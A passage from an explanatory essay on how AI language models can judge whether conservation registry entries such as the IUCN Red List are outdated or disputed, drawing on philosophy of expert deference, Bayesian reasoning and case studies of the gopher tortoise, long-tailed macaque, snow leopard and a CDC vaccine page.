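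The charity's page describes the rise in threat "from 1996 to 2023" and labels the new category "in press". The new assessment therefore probably dates from 2023, about three years before it was published. A model that found this page before July 2026 could have told users that the official category was about to change.

If entries go out of date at a rate of 1 to 3 per cent a year, the 30-year-old entry has a 26 to 59 per cent chance of being outdated. The tortoise is a single case and can't confirm those rates, but a model using them would at least have had good reason to mention the entry's date.

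The new assessment estimates that the population has fallen by about 80 per cent over 120 years, or three tortoise generations. It also cites research that predicts a further fall of 69 to 91 per cent over the next two generations. Under criterion A, a species qualifies as Critically Endangered if its population declines by at least 80 per cent over three generations, so a slightly lower estimate of the past decline would support a listing of Endangered instead, unless assessors counted future losses.

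Much of this decline must have happened before the 1996 entry. If the population shrank at a steady rate from about 1903 to 2023, it had already lost roughly 70 per cent by 1996, which is enough for Endangered. The change of category therefore probably reflects both real decline and a correction to the earlier entry. The press release's subheading, "Tortoise More Endangered Than Previously Thought", fits this reading. Whichever part was larger, "Vulnerable" was too mild an answer for a user who asked about the species in 2025.

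The US government reached a different conclusion. According to the Federal Register (2022), it has listed gopher tortoises as threatened since 1987 in the western part of their range, from the Tombigbee and Mobile rivers in Alabama to south-eastern Louisiana. Two conservation groups petitioned in January 2006 to add the eastern part. The Fish and Wildlife Service refused in October 2022, which left most gopher tortoises, including those in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina, without protection under the Endangered Species Act. WGCU's *Trump Administration removes habitat protections for 'critically endangered' gopher tortoises* (2026) reports that the government still disagreed with IUCN in July 2026.

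The formula is little help with the US decision because a calculation based on age can't detect a decision that was wrong from the start. Even if the Red List's rates applied to US listings, the four-year-old decision would have only a 4 to 11 per cent chance of being outdated. Its critics object to how the agency reached it. The Center for Biological Diversity sued over the refusal in 2023, and *Inflated predictions from a flawed model* (2024) blames a population model that the agency relied on.

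### Do models know which facts change?

A model may already have some sense of which facts go out of date. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models have this sense and whether they use it when sources conflict. The paper uses "mutability" to mean a fact's tendency to change. An athlete's team is mutable, for example, while a birthplace is not.

The researchers took 2,380 facts that changed during 2025 from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and added a similar number of stable ones. They gave eight open-weight models a question and a short paragraph containing an answer. In the two cases most relevant here, the paragraph gave either the correct new answer about a changed fact or a false answer about a stable one. A model that properly considered how likely each fact was to change would accept a new team, for example, but reject a false birthplace.

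The models mostly accepted what the paragraph said, whether it was true or false. The six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, got 52 to 83 per cent of the questions about changed facts right, depending on the model. On stable facts, they gave the paragraph's false answer 58 to 94 per cent of the time. Some of these errors are excusable, because even the best model could answer only 57 per cent of the stable questions without help.

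To find where the process failed, Wallat and colleagues used another model to examine 2,000 reasoning traces from each of two models. The larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly identified whether a fact was likely to change in 91 per cent of traces for changed facts and 79 per cent for stable ones. It used that judgement to decide whether to trust the paragraph in 63 per cent of the traces for changed facts, but in under 4 per cent of those for stable facts. The smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, seldom reached these steps. It identified a conflict between its memory and the paragraph in only 17 per cent of the stable cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it could answer half of them from memory.

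In Wallat and colleagues' own results, GPT-OSS-120B noticed a conflict in only 42 per cent of the stable cases and 20 per cent of the changed ones. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that larger models have largely solved the problem of noticing conflicts.

When the researchers prompted the models with today's date and their training cutoff, and asked them to consider whether the answer changes over time, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on changed facts rose from 52 to 72 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 64 to 75 per cent. Two of the smaller models did not improve. On stable facts, the models were about as easy to mislead as before, even though they mentioned change more often in their reasoning. These were fairly small models, mostly with cutoffs before 2025, and today's leading models may do better.

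Unlike a birthplace, a Red List category can change, but it changes less often than an athlete's team and stays the same in most years. A model that only classes it as "mutable" therefore has no basis for treating a two-year-old entry differently from a 30-year-old one. Developers can give the model the assessment date, today's date and a rough yearly rate of change. They should check the model's answers as well as its reasoning, because in this study the reasoning often changed when the answers did not.

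## Weighing the entry against newer evidence

An old entry may still be right, and if it is wrong, its age doesn't show in which direction. For example, Lucas, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Using comparative extinction risk analysis to prioritize the IUCN Red List reassessments*, followed about 1,800 amphibian species through a recent round of reassessments. Many of the old entries probably dated from 2004, but roughly 78 per cent of the species kept their category, while 14 per cent moved to a lower category of threat and 9 per cent to a higher one.

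So before it changes its answer, a model needs evidence about the species itself and a way to combine that evidence with the entry. Philosophers who study deference to experts have argued for several ways to do this, but they mostly consider an expert who is better informed now, whereas an old entry comes from experts who were better informed when they wrote it.

### More information or better judgement

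Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished two reasons for trusting an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do. An "analyst expert" is better at working out what a given piece of information implies. Red List assessors are usually both, because they have field data that few others have seen and they know the criteria and how survey results can be misleading.

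The assessors' advantage in information fades with time. A 2014 entry contains no counts from 2024, so a user with a recent survey may have relevant evidence that the assessors lacked. The polar bear's entry is a partial exception, because it rests on a forecast that covers the years since the assessment. The assessors' judgement goes out of date much more slowly. They would still know, for example, that a frog that breeds only after heavy rain can seem to vanish from a pond in a dry year.

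Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for this situation. He imagines that he completely trusts a weather forecaster's judgement, but has been secretly seeding the clouds for rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. Elga shouldn't adopt her figure, and he shouldn't ignore her either. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the cloud seeding. He calls this treating her as a "guru", and writes it as

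P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim in question, P is your own probability, P′ is the advisor's, and X is whatever you know that the advisor doesn't. For an old entry, X is the evidence that has appeared since the assessment. To judge whether the entry is outdated, the model should therefore ask which category the assessors would choose if they had that evidence too.

Suppose IUCN listed a seabird as Near Threatened in 2014, and a new survey reports that numbers have fallen by 40 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent threshold for Vulnerable under criterion A. If the surveyors visited only colonies that held half of the birds, and numbers elsewhere are steady, the whole population has fallen by 20 per cent, which is below the threshold. An assessor would also check whether the fall took place within three generations. The bird may therefore still be Near Threatened,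 even though the survey is accurate and newer than the entry.

Elga's rule works only if the model can predict how the assessors would interpret the new evidence. If it can't, it may do better to repeat the entry and mention the survey than to work out a new category from the survey.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's view should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea, which philosophers call preemption, to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which criticises the idea, summarises it as the claim that a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all her earlier reasons.

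The main argument for deferring to the entry is about track records. Suppose that Red List entries are right on 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, that a model's memory alone is right on 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44 questions in every 100. The entry will be right on 32 of those and the model's memory on 12. A model that always follows the entry gets 80 questions right. If it instead sides with its own memory in a random half of the disagreements, it loses 16 correct answers and gains 6, so it gets only 70 right.

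This is a good reason not to second-guess a recent entry because of a vague memory. But Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available. A model that can tell which entries are likely to be wrong will do better than 80 per cent by overriding those and leaving the rest alone. An old assessment date combined with a newer survey is often that sort of information.

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption and holds that an expert's testimony is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. In a case that she and others use against preemption, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's view has replaced all of the patient's own reasons about the dose, the patient seems to have no grounds left for refusing. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later added an objection about experts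 who exploit people's trust in them.

Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is more certain that 4,000 pills are too many than that the doctor is a reliable guide. The same reasoning applies to old entries. On Zagzebski's view, someone is an authority for you only if you are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the matter out yourself. An IUCN entry could easily meet that condition in 2014 and fail it in 2026, once surveyors have published new counts. The entry may then no longer have authority on that question, so a follower of Zagzebski doesn't have to repeat its 12-year-old category when there is good new evidence against it.

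The two views therefore differ less over registries than one might expect. For a recent entry, most of the evidence a model has was also available to the assessors. Lackey's approach would give that evidence little further weight, because the assessors have already taken it into account and counting it again would make the model too confident. When an entry is old and there is a good new survey, both approaches allow the model to change its answer. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing, but a model doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Lackey's approach is easier to use here because an entry can lose some of its weight as it ages, whereas on Zagzebski's view it either has authority on a question or doesn't.

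### When following the expert pays

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you defer to an expert if you would rather base every decision on her opinions than on your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

The theory was developed for "modest" experts, who aren't certain that their opinions deserve deference. In one example, you think two possibilities are equally likely. The expert would give the first a probability of 90 per cent if it were true, and the second 80 per cent if it were true. She is never sure, but in both cases she is closer to the truth than you are, so you should let her decide. If she would instead give 80 per cent to whichever possibility was false, you should decide for yourself, even if you know nothing that she doesn't. The Red List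 is also modest in a loose sense, since IUCN marks its entries "needs updating" after ten years.

You can also defer on some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues point out that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. And you can defer without copying the expert's confidence. *Local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical Alice who is overconfident when she says she is 75 per cent sure. You might put the probability lower and still do better by letting her choose than by choosing yourself.

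An old entry with no newer evidence to weigh against it is like Alice's forecast. A model should be less sure of the polar bear's category than the assessors were in 2015, but "Vulnerable" is still a much better answer than the model's own guess. A question about the bear's status in 2015 is even easier, because the assessors had that year's evidence and the model is unlikely to improve on their judgment. Deference becomes doubtful only when the question is about the present and there is good evidence from the years since the assessment. How good that evidence has to be depends on how likely the entry already was to be wrong.

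### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a species' true status is worse than the status in its entry. A new survey then reports a steep decline. Surveyors would report such a decline 60 per cent of the time if the status really were worse, and 15 per cent of the time if it weren't, perhaps because of a bad season or poorly chosen sites. The report is four times as probable if the status is worse than if it isn't.

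Bayes' rule combines these figures by multiplying odds:

odds after the survey = odds before the survey × 4

The odds before the survey are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is a probability of 63 per cent. The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 species in this position:

| Evidence so far | Species whose status is worse than listed | Species whose status is not worse | Chance that status is worse |
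|---|---|---|---|
| The entry alone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One survey reporting a steep decline | 180 | 105 | 63% |
| A second, independent survey reporting the same | 108 | 16 | 87% |
| A second report that copies the first | 180 | 105 | 63% |

One survey makes it more likely than not that the entry is too mild, but in more than a third of such cases the entry would still be sound or even too severe. With the second independent survey, the evidence that the entry is too mild becomes strong.

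The result depends heavily on both starting figures, and nobody publishes either of them for individual species. If the survey were only twice as probable when the status is worse, the chance that it is worse would rise from 30 to 46 per cent, and the entry would still be more likely than not to be severe enough. The 30 per cent is also high. It might suit a decades-old entry for a species whose forest has since burned, but only about 9 per cent of the reassessed amphibians moved to a higher category of threat. Starting from 9 per cent, the survey as originally assumed raises the chance to 28 per cent, and a second, independent survey of the same strength raises it to 61 per cent. A model can therefore be right to change its answer for one species and keep the entry for another, even if the surveys are equally good.

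The model also has to count reassuring evidence. In this example, surveyors would report no steep decline 40 per cent of the time if the species' status were worse than the entry says, and 85 per cent of the time if it weren't. A survey that finds no such decline therefore lowers the chance that the status is worse from 30 to 17 per cent. A model that searches for a species' name together with "decline" will miss many of these surveys and overestimate how many entries are out of date.

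### Counting independent sources

The report that copies the first survey adds no evidence, because it would exist whether or not the survey was right. If three news sites cover the same survey and the model treats their articles as three separate surveys, it would multiply the odds by 4 three times and arrive at a probability of 96 per cent, when the evidence supports only 63 per cent.

A conservation group's press release, a charity's species page and a local news story all give the gopher tortoise's new category, but they rely on the same IUCN assessment. A model that found all three would still have only one good source for the change. It should trace each page to the original assessment or survey and count each original once.

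Sources can also overlap in part. Two teams might publish separate analyses of counts from the same monitoring sites. If the sites are unrepresentative, both teams will be wrong, but the second team may still have caught an arithmetic mistake in the first team's work. The second analysis then deserves some weight, though less than a new survey. If it doubled the odds instead of quadrupling them, the chance in the example would rise from 63 to 77 per cent. Elga similarly says in a footnote that the weight of many people's agreement should depend on how independently they reached their conclusions.

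A source can also draw on the same data as the entry, or on the entry itself. For example, a 2018 paper may analyse counts that ended in 2012 and that assessors had already used for a 2015 entry. The paper is newer than the entry but contains no newer evidence. Overlap can make an entry seem better supported than it is. If a 2026 encyclopedia page gives a species' category, that category probably comes from the Red List, so the page doesn't confirm that it still holds.

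### Can an outsider beat the record?

Lucas and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could find entries that needed attention without fieldwork. They used 5,684 amphibian species, mostly frogs and toads, and left out Data Deficient species and those without a published range map. For each species they collected data on the size and shape of its range, traits such as body size and number of eggs, the climate and how it had changed, and signs of human pressure such as farmland and travel time to the nearest city. They trained four kinds of model, from a fairly simple regression to a neural network, to predict the Red List category from these data.

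To test the models, they removed one family of amphibians at a time, trained on the others and predicted the categories of the missing family. This is stricter than removing species at random, because a model can often predict a frog's category from its close relatives. On average the models predicted the exact category for 54 per cent of species, compared with 20 per cent in the previous study of amphibians. The models correctly predicted whether a species was threatened at all 81 per cent of the time. Since 38 per cent of the species were listed as threatened, a model that labelled every species "not threatened" would have been right 62 per cent of the time.

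"Right" here means that the prediction matched the existing entry. A perfect score would have been useless for finding errors, because the model would only have reproduced the list. The researchers were interested in the mismatches. They numbered the categories from 1 for Least Concern to 5 for Critically Endangered, averaged the predictions of the better models and subtracted the listed category. They then scored each species with

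priority = (difference)² − (disagreement among the models)²

where disagreement runs from 0 to 1. If a frog is listed as Near Threatened (2) and all the models predict Endangered (4), the difference is 2 and the priority is 4. If the models disagree with each other as much as possible, the priority falls to 3. Most differences were small, and only 17 per cent of species had one larger than a full category.

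When species were later reassessed, those that changed category had an average priority of 1.08, compared with 0.34 for those that kept theirs, so the index identified entries that were more likely to change. It was much better at finding entries that were too severe than entries that were too mild. Species that moved to a lower threat category had an average difference of −0.66, while those that moved to a higher one averaged +0.13, hardly more than the +0.04 for species that didn't move.

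The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its results section reports no significant difference between the species that moved down and those that stayed put, but its discussion describes the index as particularly good at separating these two groups. The averages support the discussion. The group counts also add up to 1,791 species, not the stated 1,772, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

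The index also exposed a mistake. In Re:wild's article, Kelsey Neam, one of the outside researchers, describes a frog that lives in a single mountain chain in south-eastern Brazil. IUCN listed it as Near Threatened, but the index showed that this category didn't fit the other facts about the species. Specialists then found that the assessors had applied the criteria inappropriately, so the entry would have been wrong even if nothing had changed in the mountains. The frog is now listed as Endangered.

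Often, though, the index was wrong and the entry was right. Neam reports many mismatches in which the index rated a species as less threatened than its entry did, and says in many of these the experts on the species "knew the reality on the ground better". The models had no data on disease or invasive species. Lucas and colleagues think this explains most of the predictions that were too low, which is plausible given how much damage the chytrid fungus has done to amphibians. A model with no data on the fungus would rate a frog with a large range and healthy forest as safe.

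This is consistent with the index's success in finding entries that were too severe, because species that moved down can have low predictions even if most low predictions are wrong. The ensemble put 31 per cent of all the species below their listed category. If the reassessed species were typical, about 550 of them had low predictions, but only 243 moved down, so more than half of the low predictions weren't followed by a move down.

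Replacing the list with the models' predictions would have been a bad idea. The old category matched the reassessment for 78 per cent of species, while the models' predictions matched existing entries for 54 per cent. This comparison is rough, since the models had to predict for families they hadn't seen, and reassessors know the previous category. But it suggests that even an old entry is usually a better guide than a prediction from general facts about a species. Lucas and colleagues don't propose replacing the list. They recommend that experts consider each mismatch individually, and that nobody use a low score as a reason to skip a reassessment.

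An AI model that answers questions can use mismatches in the same way. If it reads that a frog is listed as Near Threatened but has a declining population and only one small, shrinking patch of habitat, it should notice that these facts could meet the criteria for a higher category. It has to know the criteria well to do this. The mismatch is a reason to read the full assessment, search for newer work and perhaps tell the user, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a new category.

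### Knowing the rules and knowing the species

Current models know the criteria well. In the exam for Red List assessors described earlier, which has a pass mark of 75 per cent, the best model scored 96 per cent, or 99 when Madhavapeddy and co-authors took its most common answer to each question over five attempts. Several models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed reliably, as did Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash, which the researchers ran on a single desktop computer. Qwen3.8 Flash averaged 81 per cent, or 87 with its most common answers.

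IUCN keeps the questions and answers confidential, so the models probably hadn't memorised them, although they may well have learned from the public guidelines on which the course is based. The scores are also good by human standards. *Can Claude Code pass the IUCN Red List Assessor Exam* describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 80 per cent and passed four times out of five. Its author had just become a certified assessor with the same score. The follow-up, *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (2025), reports that by December 2025, with slightly better prompts, Claude Code was passing eight times out of eight with an average of 86 per cent. According to the exam page on Conservation Training, Red List trainers and the Red List Unit's own staff need more than the ordinary pass mark, and partner institutions can require 90 per cent or more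 from staff who manage assessments, a mark the best model would also clear.

The exam is evidence that a model can be, in Hall's terms, a fairly good analyst of Red List questions. This matters for Elga's rule because a model that can apply the criteria is more likely to predict how assessors would interpret a new survey. It should be able to infer, for instance, that a 40 per cent fall at half of a seabird's colonies doesn't establish a 40 per cent fall overall.

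The exam doesn't test whether a model has the right information about a real species or can judge the quality of that information. An assessor has to find the relevant surveys, including unpublished ones, and decide whether the surveyors looked in the right places. Often the assessor has to choose between two conflicting counts, or ask a colleague whether a forest on the map is still there. A model could score highly and still have poor judgement about any of these things.

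Results on real species have been much worse, at least for older models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five leading models on 21,955 species. They classified species correctly in 94.9 per cent of cases but gave the right conservation status in only 27.2 per cent. Uryu attributes the gap to weak reasoning about conservation. Another possible cause is that the models had never learned the entries for obscure species, or had learned old ones, which better reasoning alone wouldn't fix. Newer models may well score higher, and a model that can look up the current entry doesn't need to remember it.

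Even after looking up the entry, a model has only published evidence. A model that knows the criteria might have spotted the mistake in the Brazilian frog's listing by reading the assessment, but it couldn't know that the chytrid fungus had reached a particular stream unless someone had tested the frogs there and reported the result.

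## Judging a disputed entry

Even a recent entry can be in dispute, because informed people may object to the assessment's data, its method or the people who wrote it. A model can't judge such objections from the entry's age. Elga's rule doesn't help much either, because it relies on the assessors' judgement, which the objectors consider unsound. The model can instead read the objections and see how the registry dealt with them.

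### How to challenge a Red List entry

IUCN accepts petitions against the current listing of any species, subspecies or regional subpopulation, according to its *Assessment Petitions*. The document doesn't limit who may petition, but petitioners have to argue from the Red List criteria and the documents that support the entry. IUCN won't change a listing for political, emotional or economic reasons.

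The procedure has four steps:

1. The objector sends IUCN a draft petition. Four weeks of informal discussion follow with the specialist group responsible for the species.
2. If they can't agree, the objector files a formal petition, and IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee decides whether to accept it.
3. The committee weighs the evidence for and against the listing. The same committee writes the guidelines for applying the criteria, according to IUCN's *2023 Report* (2024).
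4. The committee publishes a ruling, which IUCN describes as binding. It can order a new assessment.

In the meantime the entry keeps its category, with the label "under petition". A model that retrieves only the category will miss the label.

### The long-tailed macaque

The long-tailed macaque is a South-East Asian monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. In 2022 IUCN moved it from Vulnerable to Endangered. The assessors projected that habitat loss and capture would reduce its numbers by at least half over the next three generations.

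The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a US lobby group for organisations that do animal research, sent IUCN a draft petition in June 2023. After informal talks failed, IUCN accepted a formal petition that October, according to NABR (2024), and NABR expanded it the following February. NABR's *Petition Challenging the Red-List Status of Long-Tailed Macaque* (2024) asked IUCN to return the species to Least Concern, its category before IUCN first raised it to Vulnerable.

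One of its arguments was about generation length, which matters because criterion A measures decline over three generations. The assessors had used a figure of 13.9 years, which comes from a standard formula for mammals:

generation length = age at first breeding + 0.29 × (maximum age − age at first breeding)

Macaques first breed at 3.9 years. The calculation used a maximum age of 38.5, the age of a single captive male. NABR substituted 22 years, a published figure for wild macaques, and got a generation length of 9.1 years. At the assessors' yearly rate of decline, the population would then fall by 36.5 per cent over three generations instead of 50 per cent.

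IUCN (2024) largely agreed in its June ruling. The committee noted that wild females breed until about 24 and set the generation length at 10 years. It didn't redo the projection, but the same arithmetic gives a fall of about 39 per cent, which is enough for Vulnerable but not for Endangered. The assessors had told NABR that a shorter generation length wouldn't affect the listing, but at their own projected rate of decline, it would. Neither 36.5 nor 39 per cent supports Least Concern, so to get that listing, NABR also had to show that the projected rate was too high.

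Nuttall and colleagues (2022) surveyed wildlife in a protected area in Cambodia in seven years between 2010 and 2020, producing one of the few sets of repeated counts. The assessors compared the first count with the last and reported a 50 per cent decline. NABR objected that the assessors had ignored the counts in between, and that Nuttall's team had described the population as stable.

The committee agreed that comparing two points was the wrong method. A curve fitted to all the counts gives a decline of just under 30 per cent in ten years. But the committee rejected the conclusion that the population was stable. Nuttall's team had resampled their data many times and found a downward trend in 71 per cent of the resamples. They had decided in advance to call a trend a decline only if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of them. That threshold reduces the risk of reporting a false decline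 but makes it easier to miss a real one. Under the Red List's rules, assessors should be precautionary but realistic, so the committee thought 71 per cent was enough. It also reasoned that macaques outside the protected area, where there were fewer guards, were probably doing no better.

If a decline of just under 30 per cent in ten years continued for three ten-year generations, it would exceed 60 per cent, well past the threshold for Endangered. The committee wrote that there was "71% certainty to suspect" a fall of that size. This overstates the case, because 71 per cent of the resamples showed any decline at all, so the chance of a fall of more than 60 per cent must be lower. A further count from 2022 supported the committee's view, since it steepened the trend to over 4 per cent a year.

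The hardest argument to settle was about habitat. Long-tailed macaques do well around farms, temples and towns, and NABR argued that gains there could offset losses in the forest. It quoted ecologists who said the species was not globally endangered. The assessors replied that people see these monkeys more often, but their densities near people are actually lower and they face more capture and conflict there. The committee sided with the assessors while admitting "substantial uncertainty". It also dismissed a growing population on Bali as unrepresentative, because people feed those monkeys and give them medical care. It didn't discuss a paper NABR cited that inferred a five- to tenfold increase in Thailand.

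NABR also complained about the assessment's language, and the committee agreed almost completely. The assessors had used words such as "insidious" and "ominous" and had presented conservation measures as moral duties. The committee ruled that this fell short of the objectivity it expects and undermined the assessment's appearance of neutrality.

The committee concluded that the evidence for Endangered was adequate but badly organised, and ordered a reassessment within eight months. The reassessment had to use the ten-year generation, tabulate the evidence by region, include evidence against the listing and state the range of plausible categories. If the assessors missed the deadline or their reassessment failed the committee's review, the species would return to its previous category. IUCN kept the "under petition" label during the reassessment, according to its *What's New*.

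IUCN published the reassessment in October 2025 and kept the macaque as Endangered. The assessors inferred that numbers had fallen by 50 to 70 per cent over the past three generations, or 30 years, according to Aarhus University's *Research contributes to updating the IUCN Red List for the long-tailed macaque*. They also expected a similar fall over the next 30 years. This is a stronger basis than the 2022 entry had, because a past decline can be checked against past counts. However, the estimate still isn't a census, and its lower end is exactly the threshold for Endangered.

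### Who had an interest in the macaque's category

Each side accused the other of bias. Hank Jenkins, who filed a separate complaint with IUCN, alleged that the assessors had conflicts of interest. Mongabay, an environmental news site, attributes that allegation to NABR's complaint, but NABR distinguishes its complaint from his in its own documents. NABR did ask for new assessors who had no role in advocacy. It also pointed out that the only named reviewer of the 2022 assessment was the deputy chair of the primate specialist group, who then ran the informal talks about that assessment.

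The concern about advocacy had some basis. One of the 2022 authors, Lisa Jones-Engel, is a primatologist who, according to Mongabay, works with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group that has petitioned the US government to protect the macaque. IUCN announced in October 2025 that an internal investigation had found no breach of its conflict-of-interest policy and that the emotive language had not affected the listing. Compliance with the policy doesn't rule out that some authors had a stake in the result, and Malene Friis Hansen led both the 2022 assessment and the new one.

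NABR's interest is plainer. Mongabay reports that its board includes the vice president for global procurement at Charles River Laboratories, which buys long-tailed macaques. Chowdhury explains in *Animal Law Review* that a higher category could also lead to tighter trade rules under CITES. NABR's scientific support is also less independent than it looks. Its petition cites a paper by the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and a co-author, which put the macaque's risk of extinction at "very low". In a later statement, NABR (2025) names Hilborn as a member of its own review team. That October, NABR's *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps for accurate reassessment* (2025) publicised a journal article, which Hilborn also helped write, that called the population estimate used by IUCN a serious underestimate.

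None of this makes NABR wrong about generation length, since anyone can check that calculation, and the committee did. A speaker's interest matters more when the claim depends on their judgement, as with whether gains near towns offset losses in the forest. A model should therefore give less weight to both sides' opinions on such questions, and check the arithmetic whoever supplied it.

NABR also argued in 2025 that IUCN can't consistently call the macaque endangered and list it among the world's worst invasive species. The two listings are consistent because the Red List assessment covers the species' native range, and the macaque can be declining there while overrunning islands where people have introduced it.

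### The snow leopard

The objectors thought the evidence was too thin to raise the macaque's category, and nine years ago snow leopard researchers made the same objection to lowering the snow leopard's.

IUCN moved the snow leopard from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2017. According to Snow Leopard Trust's *Frequently Asked Questions on Snow Leopard’s Red List Status*, the experts preparing the assessment had split into two groups and submitted rival versions, and IUCN's reviewers preferred the one that proposed Vulnerable. The trust, a conservation charity, had favored Endangered, and its science director, Charudutt Mishra, was among those who argued for it.

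The relevant part of criterion C combines a population size with a rate of decline. Endangered requires fewer than 2,500 mature animals and a decline of at least 20 per cent over two generations. Vulnerable requires fewer than 10,000 and a decline of at least 10 per cent over three generations. The dispute was mostly about whether there were more than 2,500 mature animals.

Ale and Mishra set out their objections in a 2018 letter to *Science*, quoted in Mongabay's *Range countries to lead new estimate of global snow leopard population* (2018). The new estimates ran from 4,678 to 8,745 animals in 44 per cent of the range. But 63 of the 69 samples behind them came from expert opinion and searches for tracks and other signs. Researchers had used reliable methods, such as camera traps and genetics, in barely 2 per cent of the range, and mostly in the best habitat.

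They also objected to the assessors' method of estimating the number of mature animals, which assumed that a quarter of two-year-olds could breed. Mishra replied that nobody had recorded a wild snow leopard breeding at two, and that zoos had recorded only three cases in 344 births. The assumption could have mattered a good deal because, at the lowest estimate of 4,678 animals, more than 53 per cent would have to be mature to pass the threshold of 2,500.

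Other objections had nothing to do with how many snow leopards there were. The Snow Leopard Trust warned in its *Statement on IUCN Red List Status Change of the Snow Leopard* that governments might find it harder to justify conservation if people believed the cat was doing better. Mallon and Jackson (2017), in *A downlist is not a demotion*, report that some commenters opposed any change in principle, because this was "not the right time" or it would send the wrong message. Both men supported the move to Vulnerable, so they had reason to highlight their opponents' weaker arguments, but they acknowledge that others raised real questions about the data.

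The governments of all 12 countries where snow leopards live rejected the change until someone had carried out a proper survey. Six of them now have rigorous national estimates, and a set of reports on all 12, *The Status of Snow Leopards Across High Asia* (2026), accompanied the next reassessment, which IUCN published on 3 December 2026. The assessors estimate 6,118 mature snow leopards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5,352 to 7,006, according to *New IUCN Global Assessment Offers Clearest Picture Yet of Snow Leopards* (2026), a press release from the Wildlife Conservation Society, whose Mongolia director led the assessment. The assessors also project a decline of at least 10 per cent over three generations, about 24 years, and kept the species listed as Vulnerable.

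Even the lower end of the interval is more than twice the 2,500 limit for Endangered, and the upper end is well below 10,000, so the population size fits Vulnerable comfortably. The decline is less clear-cut because the published figure is the minimum that this part of the criterion requires. A 10 per cent fall is also smaller than the margin of error on the count, so two surveys as good as this one, 24 years apart, could easily miss it. The assessors relied instead on documented local losses and continuing threats. Anyone challenging the 2026 entry would do better to question the decline than the count.

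The new count suggests that Vulnerable was also the better category in 2017. If the species has been declining since then, it must have had well over 2,500 mature animals at the time. The critics were still right about the quality of the evidence. For example, Snow Leopard Trust's *How Do You Count a Ghost Cat?* reports that a large survey in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh found the earlier opinion-based figure was much too high. An entry can be correct even when critics have found real faults in the evidence behind it.

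The higher estimate doesn't mean that snow leopards have recovered. Suppose surveyors count 100 cats in 40 valleys, and ten years later count 170 in 80 valleys, including only 90 in the original 40. The total has risen, but the count has fallen in the valleys surveyed both times. WCS attributes the increase in the new estimate to better methods and wider surveys. Mallon and Jackson had explained the higher estimates of 2017 in the same way.

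In October 2026, China's forestry administration announced that the country's snow leopard population had doubled from about 2,500 in 2013 to about 5,000, and credited conservation (Xinhua, *China strengthens protection for growing snow leopard population*, 2026). Some of that growth may be real, but nobody can separate it from better counting unless surveyors used comparable methods in the same places both times. A model that finds the announcement should report the current estimate and treat the doubling as unproven.

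### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025, critics of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a more serious charge, that the agency had moved the text of an official web page away from strong evidence. The page is not a registry entry, but people and AI models consult it in much the same way.

The CDC had long told readers that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote the page to say that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed up with an asterisk, and the agency explained in a note that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the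 Senate health committee. A model that retrieved only the heading would have taken the page to mean the opposite of the agency's new position.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Autism Science Foundation objected, as did Cassidy, a doctor. In December the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies published since 2010 and reaffirmed that the evidence shows no causal link.

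The agency's argument fails because no study can rule out every possible effect. A study can only show how large an effect it could have missed. In July 2025, Andersson and colleagues published a Danish study of about 1.2 million children and the aluminium in their early vaccines. They found no increase in autism, which is strong evidence because a study that large would very probably have detected even a moderate increase. In the dispute over macaques in a Cambodian forest, "no significant effect" is weak evidence because seven counts at one site were too few to tell a stable population from a steep decline.

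The CDC can revise the page again at any time without a petition. A model should therefore retrieve the current version before telling a user the agency's position, and it should give that version's date. Whatever its wording, the page is only one piece of evidence on whether vaccines cause autism, and the model should weigh it against the large body of research.

### Tests for judging a dispute

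A model should first separate objections about data from objections about consequences. Warnings that a lower category will send the wrong message may be true, and Mallon and Jackson acknowledge that some donors fund only species in the highest categories. But a loss of funding next year isn't evidence about how many snow leopards there are now. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that IUCN must not let public outcry influence its assessments, even if a lower category disrupts a good conservation programme. The model has to sort objections by their content rather than by who makes them, because the same organisation often makes both kinds, as the Snow Leopard Trust did.

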